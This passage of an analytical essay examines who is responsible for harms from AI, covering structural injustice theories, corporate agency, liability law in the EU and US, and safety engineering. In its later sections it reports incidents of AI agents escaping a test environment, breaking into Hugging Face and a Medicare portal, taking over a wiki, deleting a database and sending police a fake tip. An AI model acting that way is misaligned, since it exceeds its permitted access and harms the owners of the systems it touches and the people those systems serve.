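According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Young accepts that others may criticise people for doing too little or for doing something ineffective, and she ends a chapter by calling for public pressure and "a measure of indignation". But it's hard to see how we could be indignant with someone without blaming them. Rastogi (2025), a thesis about two fictional people who hold different positions in a sweatshop system, argues that duties of Young's kind can lead to moral scrutiny and even blame. A defender of Young could answer that blame makes people defensive, which might be a good reason not to voice it but doesn't show that nobody deserves it.

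Nussbaum seems right about the chief executive, who had a definite task and the means to do it. She would be to blame for her inaction, though not for the unequal health care that existed before her company did. The case of someone who uses the hospital and has never joined a campaign is less clear. Young lets people choose which injustices to work on, because nobody has time for all of them. A person who did nothing about this algorithm may have spent years on housing, so their inaction here shows little about whether they are to blame.

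This freedom to choose leads to another objection, that a duty shared by everyone binds no one. If each of a million people may reasonably leave a problem to the others, it may never get solved, and there will be no one in particular to criticize. Maeve McKeown, a political theorist who develops Young's work, makes the duty more concrete in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, which argues that it requires people to take part in global civil society. Someone who takes no part at all has therefore failed in that duty.

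The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel offered a better answer, at least where a particular job has to be done. According to *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026), Apel held that people share a responsibility to discover and discuss common problems and to make sure that somebody is given the task of solving them. Buddeberg's example is the European AI Office, which the European Commission set up. Once an office like this exists, the vague duty that everyone shared becomes a set of specific duties for its staff, and others can tell whether they are carrying them out. Everyone else still has to notice if the office lacks money or does its job badly.

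### Is Young too easy on the powerful?

Young writes that when activists blame executives of multinational retailers for conditions in the factories, the executives "rightly become indignant". Many readers will find this too generous to the executives, who choose the suppliers and negotiate the prices. Young herself complains that they typically give more money and attention to advertising than to the people who make the clothes.

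McKeown's answer is to divide structural injustice into three types. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, explain them as follows:

- **Pure** structural injustice comes from people acting in morally acceptable ways, without meaning to harm or exploit anyone.
- **Avoidable** structural injustice persists because powerful agents could change the structure and don't. McKeown's example is homelessness in rich countries, which she thinks their governments could end.
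- **Deliberate** structural injustice persists because powerful agents keep it going for their own gain. Here McKeown uses sweatshops, the same case as Young. She argues that multinationals lobby governments to keep wages low and threaten to take their business elsewhere.

McKeown holds that in the avoidable and deliberate types, the powerful agents have a moral responsibility to change the structure. This demands more of them than joining everyone else in a common effort. It also fits the sweatshops better than Young's treatment did, if the companies really do lobby in this way. A brand that does is in the same position as an AI lab that lobbies against a penalty for rushing.

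Branford and Kraft apply the three types to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to rank systems on public leaderboards. A high rank brings a lab prestige and customers. But one review they cite found that more than half of 445 language model benchmarks had a disputed definition of what they measured, or none at all. The most popular benchmarks mostly test English, so researchers who work on less common languages get less recognition, and developers have less reason to serve the people who speak them. Small labs also can't afford to compete for the top places. Most of this happens without bad intentions, since a researcher who reports a benchmark score is only doing what journals and colleagues expect.

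Branford and Kraft classify this case as avoidable, although it looks like the pure type. The harms are no longer a surprise, and the pair argue that the large companies whose benchmarks and scores dominate the field have a real capacity to change it. They don't measure that capacity, but they mention that OpenAI has published its reasons for no longer using one well-known coding benchmark, which suggests that a leading lab can abandon a test it considers flawed. It would be much harder for one lab to change what the whole field counts as progress.

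They also describe conduct that we can judge without a theory of structural responsibility. OpenAI paid for a difficult mathematics benchmark and agreed with the organisation that built it to keep the funding secret until OpenAI released a model that scored well on it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's results for one family of models "were fudged a little bit". If these accounts are correct, we can blame the companies in the ordinary way, even though most people who use benchmarks have done nothing wrong.

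McKeown's types are harder to apply when several actors share the power to change something. In the race between AI labs, a single lab may be unable to make its rivals slow down, while a government could penalise all of them for rushing. The same danger can be unavoidable for the lab but avoidable for the government. So before we call a harm avoidable, we have to say who could avoid it and what they would have to give up to do so.

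### Can a company be responsible?

Most of the powerful agents in these examples are organisations. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, and that blaming a company therefore needn't be shorthand for blaming the people who run it.

Part of their argument is a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company's policy is to release a new model if and only if its safety tests and its monitoring are both good enough. Three directors vote.

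| | Are the tests good enough? | Is the monitoring good enough? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority views together contradict the policy, because a majority thinks each safeguard is good enough and a majority also thinks the company should hold the model back. A group that wants to act consistently therefore can't adopt the majority view on every question and needs a procedure for resolving such conflicts. The board might vote on the two safeguards and then apply the policy. The company would then release the model, acting on a view that two of its three directors reject.

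Being an agent isn't enough to make an organisation responsible, since a dog is an agent too. List and Pettit set three further conditions, none of which requires the organisation to feel guilt. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand the options and get the evidence it needs to judge them, and have control over which option it takes. A company can meet the last condition even though it acts only through people, because its procedures can ensure that somebody, no matter who, will carry out the decision.

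If we refused to hold organisations responsible, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that nobody could be blamed for what they did together. List and Pettit want to prevent this without excusing individuals who have also done wrong. They think it can make sense to treat a group as responsible even when its procedures are still poor, because this pushes it to improve them. On this view, Uber's self-driving division could hardly excuse itself by saying that it had no safety department or formal safety plan.

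Like Bovens's corporate accountability, List and Pettit's theory doesn't help with harms that no single organisation caused. The AI industry as a whole has no procedure for reaching a judgement and acting on it, so by their conditions it can't be a responsible agent, although every company in it might be. A body that could make and enforce decisions for the industry would change this, and Young's model gives people a reason to create one.

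### Bringing the theories to AI

Writers who apply these ideas to AI mostly agree that the duty to prevent unjust outcomes extends well beyond engineers. They disagree about how to identify who has this duty and what it requires.

Himmelreich and Lim argue that every individual and organisation has some responsibility for structural injustice, and that those who contributed more to it, or have more power to correct it, may have to do more. They reject the views that the state alone should deal with it and that nobody is responsible for it. Their position resembles Young's, but she doubted that we could usually trace how much each person contributed. Himmelreich and Lim say that some agents may still deserve blame.

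Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, trace medical AI from the choice of a problem to its use in clinics, and find people with responsibility whom a search for a biased algorithm would miss. In the United States, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. The two diseases are similarly severe, but research funding per patient is 3.4 times higher for cystic fibrosis. Because funding influences which problems researchers choose, the people who fund medical research share responsibility for whom medical AI helps, even if they never deal with an algorithm.

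Branford and Kraft take the idea of "tracing" a harm to a wrongdoer from Jude Browne, who wrote about AI and structural injustice in 2023. They warn that tracing can find a real culprit and still miss most of what produced the harm. But following McKeown, they also look for agents with the power to change the system, which returns attention to particular companies.

Buddeberg thinks of responsibility as a practice in which people justify what they do to everyone it affects. This includes questioning the rules themselves, so a company that obeys the law may still have to explain why the law is fair. One of her main examples is data labelling for AI systems. Drawing on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, she describes workers in East Africa and South-East Asia with very short contracts, long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Their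 situation closely resembles that of the sweatshop workers Young discusses, except that far fewer AI users know these workers exist. On Buddeberg's view, a company would owe them an explanation of these terms that they could accept. Himmelreich and Lim's approach would focus more on who contributed to the conditions and who could improve them.

Buddeberg's approach depends on open public debate, and she acknowledges that the companies in question own many of the platforms where that debate would take place. She replies that the duty to fight injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to spend their limited time on public debate, a trade union or a lawsuit.

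### What 272 experts think

Asking people who know the industry well might resolve some of this disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. They considered 24 risks, each expert rating only those they knew about, and scored seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

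Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same for most of them. Members of the public and others affected by AI without necessarily using it received 2 to 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that they lack "the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks, and that giving them responsibility could misplace accountability. The ratings fit Young's view that power increases responsibility better than her view that victims share responsibility, though she too would object to shifting the burden onto victims.

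The study is useful evidence of what informed people expect from developers and governments. But its definition of responsibility combined how far an actor ought to lead efforts against a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A government could get a 5 because it ought to act, because it is able to, or both. The ratings also don't show whether the experts thought anyone was to blame. A company that carelessly caused a harm and an agency that had no part in it could get the same score.

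Separate questions would have made the answers clearer, but they wouldn't have settled the moral issue. Experts on AI risk probably know better than most of us who could prevent a particular harm, and evidence can correct them if they are wrong. Whether it is fair to make that person or company bear the burden is a moral question. The study describes disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that it depends more on values than on facts, and gives the example of how much weight distant causes should have compared with immediate ones. The experts gave fairly low ratings to the companies that supply data and computing power. Someone could accept every fact the experts relied on and still rate those suppliers higher, because they think a company that supplies a careless lab is partly responsible for what the lab does.

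The choice of experts also matters. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America, and members qualified through their work or research on AI. Choosing specialists is sensible for estimating risks, but if responsibility means justifying our actions to the people they affect, as Buddeberg argues, specialists can't accept that justification on behalf of a data worker in East Africa.

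## Can the law hold organisations responsible instead of individuals?

If a company can be an agent in its own right, as List and Pettit argue, a court should be able to make it pay for a harm without first deciding which employee was to blame. The law already offers several ways to do this, which differ mainly in what the injured person, known as the claimant, has to prove.

| Form of liability | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant doesn't have to prove |
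|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | The company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and so caused her harm | Which employee made the mistake |
| **Vicarious liability** | An employee committed a legal wrong against her in the course of the job | That the employer did anything wrong |
| **Strict product liability** | The product was defective and the defect caused her harm | That anybody was careless |
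| **Compulsory insurance** | Whatever the form of liability behind her claim requires | The same as without insurance, but there is money to pay her |

Negligence law works well for cases like the Uber crash, where a claimant could point to the lack of a safety department. It works less well when an AI system does something new, because a company has to guard only against risks it could reasonably have foreseen. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, and it shrinks in the same way if the company could have foreseen the general kind of failure.

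Vicarious liability makes employers liable for wrongs committed by their employees. An AI agent isn't an employee, and the law doesn't treat its actions as wrongs committed by the AI. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. He points to Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Schneier says that if this defence worked, companies would have a reason to replace staff with software to avoid liability for mistakes.

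### What a company gains by being careful

Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose an AI company can spend 100,000 euros on a precaution that cuts the chance of a 10 million euro loss from 2% to 0.5%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by 150,000 euros, from 200,000 to 50,000. A company that is liable for every such loss would therefore save 50,000 euros on average by taking the precaution.

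A negligence rule has the same effect as strict liability here if courts consider it careless to skip the precaution. However, the company bears the remaining 0.5% risk under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence because the company has taken reasonable care.

If victims can trace only 30% of these losses to the company, its expected saving falls to 45,000 euros and it doesn't take the precaution, even though the precaution would still prevent 150,000 euros of expected harm. The company would take the precaution only if it expected to pay for more than two-thirds of the losses. Courts could make up for this by raising the damages, but they would have to award over 22 million euros for each traced loss of 10 million euros.

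A small company may not have 10 million euros to lose. If a start-up has only 4 million, the precaution saves it at most 60,000 euros, even if victims can trace every loss. Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that has to cover the full 10 million would charge at least 200,000 euros without the precaution and could charge as little as 50,000 with it. However, this works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and estimate what it is worth, which is difficult because AI agents have such a short history of claims. Insurance also doesn't solve the tracing problem, because the insurer pays only when somebody can show that the company is liable.

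### Europe's rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies strict liability to software, including AI. It covers products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Suppose a health app gives a patient bad advice about her medicine and she ends up in hospital. She must prove that the app was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. She must also prove that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company must hand over the relevant evidence it holds. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult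 to prove and she shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

If the fault lay in a language model that the app's maker rented from a large laboratory, both companies could be liable, and the patient could claim the full amount from either. The companies can argue afterwards about their shares. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. No company can use its terms of service to avoid paying her.

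A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. This leaves a small responsibility gap. But the test is what science could discover, not what the company knew, and a company that can still update its software counts as controlling it.

The directive covers a narrower range of harm. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. If a bank's lending model turns down a creditworthy applicant, she has suffered none of these harms and would need another law, such as one against discrimination.

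The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of those other claims easier. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases where the claimant has to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, having announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

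### Google's summaries in the German courts

In January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's name and the German word for a scam produced an AI summary describing the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the court found that the system had confused the publisher and a related company with other, shadier businesses. The two companies complained in February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and directed the companies to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information.

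On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. The editors' headnotes to the ruling, LG München I (2026), describe AI summaries as the search company's own content, so the legal protection for search engines and hosts doesn't apply. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court thought the summary had reworked its sources into assertions that none of them contained. The court also rejected the defence that users should check the answers themselves. According to PPC Land, it further reasoned that treating the summaries as ordinary search results would leave victims with no legal remedy.

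The judges didn't have to find that an engineer, or even the company, had been careless, partly because the publishers wanted an order to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault. Damages would usually require such proof. The order can still affect individuals, because if Google breaks it, the penalty can be a fine of up to 250,000 euros or the detention of members of its management.

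Other German courts may not follow Munich. Vetrugno sees a convergence, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court refused to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial communication, because users understand that the information comes from other websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly contradict each other. In June, Google was preparing to appeal against the Munich decision.

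### The American bet on lawsuits

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, and the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress AI would be safest if its creators had to pay for the harm their products cause.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, has a similar view. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson used to worry more about enforcement going too far. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and warned that such penalties might discourage innovation. The agency later cancelled the order. But on 25 September 2026 he criticised the habit of describing AI agents as if they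 were people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, we don't ask what to do about the tool. He still thought it too early for new laws. Within days, reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems.

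Ferguson's comparison works for a tool that follows its instructions. But the incidents that had changed the debate involved agents doing things nobody had told them to do, and some laws fit these badly. The main American hacking law applies to people who access a computer intentionally. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that agents don't act independently of their creators, but hacking laws are poorly suited to them. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, warned in Stanciuc's article that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, is more confident about existing law, and in Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) she calls for the government to enforce it against AI companies. Khan and Weil could both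 be right, because a company that isn't liable under the hacking law may still have been negligent or have broken consumer law.

Members of Congress have proposed different ways to close the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is close to a negligence rule. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

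### Who answered for the agents of 2026?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. According to the law firm DWT (2026), OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. But even if the EU's new directive had already applied, Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under it, because only natural persons can.

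Identifying the company behind the breach of an Australian government website took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. It told the agency in charge of the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

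The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach later that month. He called it unacceptable and told OpenAI's Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, so a claim for damages would mostly concern the cost of investigating and repairing the portal.

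In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there and reconstructed the deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it. The company then promised a framework for disclosing such events. It also sent an incident report to EU regulators, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

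In all three cases the company had to answer, at least to the public, and the reports don't single out an engineer, which is what critics of individual blame have asked for. But in two of the cases outsiders depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to look for and disclose, or on unusually determined researchers. A company that pays only for harm someone can trace has a financial reason not to look very hard. OpenAI did look in the Australian case, and its findings drew it into a diplomatic dispute.

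Liability law alone doesn't remove this temptation. Under the EU directive, a company has to disclose the evidence it has, so a company that kept no records may have nothing to hand over. Duties to keep records and report incidents would help more, and the EU AI Act contains some of them. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing.

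### Sharing the bill along the supply chain

OpenAI both built and ran the agents in these cases. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a smaller accident in April 2026 that involved several companies. PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on a model from Anthropic. The agent deleted the firm's main database, which was on another company's cloud service. PocketOS could blame Cursor, Cursor could blame Anthropic, and any of them could ask why the agent had been able to delete something so important.

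Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish four responses to harm in an AI supply chain. For PocketOS they would look like this:

- **Recourse** stops the harm, for instance by switching the agent off.
- **Repair** corrects it, here by restoring the database.
- **Reparation** compensates the firm and its customers for what they lost.
- **Prevention** keeps other agents from doing the same thing.

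Damages give a victim reparation, while an order like the one in Munich gives them recourse. The victim may have to seek each from a different company. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a supplier's model update can introduce a fault into a customer's product without the customer knowing or being able to reverse the update. Large suppliers can also impose terms that disclaim responsibility, and customers with few alternatives have to accept them. There is no standard way to trace a fault from one company to the next, so a victim may go from one help desk to another without success.

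Hopkins and colleagues reason from theory and examples, including a health care system in three imaginary markets, so they can't say how often victims get redress. Xiao and colleagues come closer to measuring this, having found that few recorded AI incidents led to any remedy.

Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility among companies according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. They observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. Companies that adapt a model for a particular purpose may have less technical skill, while the organisation that uses it understands how it is used but may not have heard about the weaknesses. Under their proposal, the organisation using the system would still be primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI to such organisations, funded the research, but the proposal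 would require more of suppliers than rules that apply only to their customers would.

Reed and colleagues write about regulation, but a court could use the same criteria to divide damages. It would have to ask what each company should have known, because otherwise a developer could reduce its share by not testing its model.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would place liability mainly on the developer. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system without permission, but they could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer could be sued and could pay. International treaties on nuclear accidents take a simpler approach, making the plant's operator liable almost regardless of fault and requiring it to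 have insurance. This spares victims a long argument about who made which part, but it gives suppliers less reason to be careful. The EU directive seems a better compromise for AI, because the victim can claim the full amount from any liable company and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves.

### Innovation, small firms and open models

The usual objection to stricter liability is that it will hold back useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Schneier, who supports the Munich ruling, concedes that it could be devastating for Google's summaries if it stands. In tests, about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, which he calculates would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The true figure must be lower, since not every search produces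 a summary. He accepts that most errors are harmless but thinks it would be good if Google had to make them much rarer.

The objection is stronger for products that help people who don't pay for them. Suppose a medical AI tool prevents 1 million euros of harm to patients each year, causes 300,000 euros of harm to other patients and earns its maker 200,000 euros. Under strict liability the maker would lose 100,000 euros a year and might withdraw the tool, although patients as a whole would be 700,000 euros better off with it. The maker could raise the price, but a hospital with a fixed budget might not pay it. Under a negligence rule, a maker that had been careful would not be liable and could keep selling the tool, but the injured patients would go uncompensated.

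Legal advice and insurance also take a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree not to recover its losses from that company if the software is defective. This modest concession is a sensible way to help start-ups, although the injured person can still claim directly from either the manufacturer or the start-up.

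Company liability is harder to apply to open models, which anyone can download and change. Volunteers who publish a model can't recall every copy, and they may have earned nothing from it. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a commercial product on such a model is still liable for the product. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers probably can't use the exemption, because supplying something free of charge can still be commercial.

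Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies an open model at home counts as its manufacturer only if they then supply it or put it into use commercially. If they only run it privately, a victim could still sue them for negligence, but would have to find them first. After an OpenClaw agent attacked a programmer online, nobody could identify its operator for more than a week.

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes how three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, try to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. They borrow from medieval English law on animals. A harmless chatbot with a clear owner is like a pet dog, and a riskier system with an owner is like a dangerous dog that needs closer control. An open model with many versions and no single owner is like a fox,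 which people mostly tolerated. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves, which medieval communities tried to eliminate. The Hugging Face breach was more like a dangerous dog getting out, because OpenAI acknowledged its agents within five days, though Farrar presents it as one version of the wolf scenario.

### Harm with nobody to sue

Company liability deals fairly well with the complaint that engineers take the blame for their employers' decisions. It can also reduce some harms with structural causes. If two labs rush to beat each other and one releases a model that injures people, the victims can sue that lab. In the two-lab game, an expected cost of more than 1 for rushing was enough to make both labs careful. But the lab has to be able to pay. If a disaster is already big enough to bankrupt the lab and exhaust its insurance, a worse one costs the lab nothing more.

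Courts have sometimes relaxed the need to trace a harm to one company. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a woman injured by DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She couldn't show whose pills had injured her because many companies had made the drug. The court allowed her to claim from several of them according to their market shares. A similar rule might work if several labs sold models with the same defect. However, the woman could identify a definite injury, the product that had caused it and the companies that had sold it, which someone harmed by AI might not be able to do.

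A family that pays more for maize after an accurate forecast may have none of these. It can't show how much of the increase came from the bad harvest and how much from hoarding. The forecast wasn't defective, and the growers who held back their maize were free to sell it when they liked, so the family could sue all of them and still lose.

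## Can rules and oversight prevent harm without finding a culprit?

Courts usually award damages only after something has gone wrong, and a family that pays more for maize may receive none. Governments can also make rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. If a factory inspector finds a machine with no guard, she can order the owner to fit one without first working out who left it off. Engineers responsible for aircraft, power stations and chemical plants have thought about safety this way for decades, and several governments now apply the idea to AI.

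### What safety engineers learned from accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Perrow objected to blaming the operators, who had acted sensibly on what they could see.

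Perrow thought two properties made such accidents likely. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of a system affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next, with no slack in which to stop it. A system with both will occasionally have a serious accident however careful people are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

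An AI agent with access to a company's database has both properties to some degree, as PocketOS found when its coding agent deleted the database. But Perrow thought most accidents had more ordinary causes, such as a faulty part or managers who cut corners, so his theory doesn't excuse everyone who runs a complicated system.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who investigated the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, is more hopeful. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Every dangerous system needs limits, and people at several levels have to enforce them, from legislators and regulators down to managers and operators. Each level needs the authority to act and reliable information about what is happening below it. Accidents happen when some part of this control fails, even if every component works. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, although the sensors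 and software did what their designers specified. The software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

For the Tempe crash, the limit to enforce might be that a test car must always have something able to stop it in time. Control was weak at every level: the operator was distracted, her managers seldom checked on her, and state and federal authorities left safety largely to Uber. An inquiry using Leveson's approach would look for a fix at each level and could recommend them all without deciding how to divide the blame.

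Roel Dobbe applies Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that technical choices about the model alone can't make an AI system safe, because the hazards also depend on who uses it, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. A hospital following this advice would start from a loss it wants to prevent, such as very sick patients missing extra care, and work backwards through everything that could cause it. Before buying the software, it might then question the use of past spending as a measure of need.

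This approach answers the complaint about blaming individuals well, because it treats a distracted operator as a sign that something is wrong higher up. It is less suited to harms that no organisation controls, because Leveson's method works best when somebody has authority over the whole system and people agree on which losses are unacceptable. An airline roughly meets those conditions, but a group of competing AI labs doesn't.

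### How aviation trades blame for information

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The system works roughly like this:

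1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts may phone for details. They then remove the names and send the reporter a stamped slip as proof of the report.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. The anonymous report goes into a database that anyone can search.
4. The FAA can't use the report to punish the reporter. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the past five years.

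The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA gives up penalising some careless pilots, and in return it learns about near misses that would otherwise stay secret. This is probably worthwhile, but it is hard to say how many lives it has saved, because flying became much safer over the same decades for reasons that include better aircraft and training. Reporting is voluntary, so the database shows what kinds of things go wrong but not how often.

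Copying the system for AI would take care. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a licence, which the regulator can promise not to take. An engineer at an AI lab has no licence and mainly fears the employer. Companies raise a different problem because they may profit from the practices they report. Immunity could reasonably cover honest mistakes that a company reports quickly, but it would be hard to justify for a risk the company knew about and kept taking to save money.

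### What the law requires of AI companies

Most risk management in AI is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. The most extensive rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. In the United States, California's SB 53 applies to developers of very large models, and New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use hiring algorithms.

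| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, general-purpose models** | Developers | Keep technical documentation. For the most capable models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| **AI Act, high-risk uses** | Developers and deployers | Developers manage risks and keep records before and after sale. Deployers monitor the system and assign people to oversee it | Usually the developer first, then national authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
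| **SB 53** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents. Those with over $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety plan | California's emergency services office and attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| **Local Law 144** | Employers | Get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants | Private auditors and a city agency | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |

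The AI Act uses the word "systemic" differently from Schim van der Loeff and colleagues. Under the Act, systemic risks are the large-scale risks of the most capable models, and they may well have a culprit. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which helps developers comply, lists four that they should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

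The high-risk rules would have covered the bank's lending model and the employer's hiring tool from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. Rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

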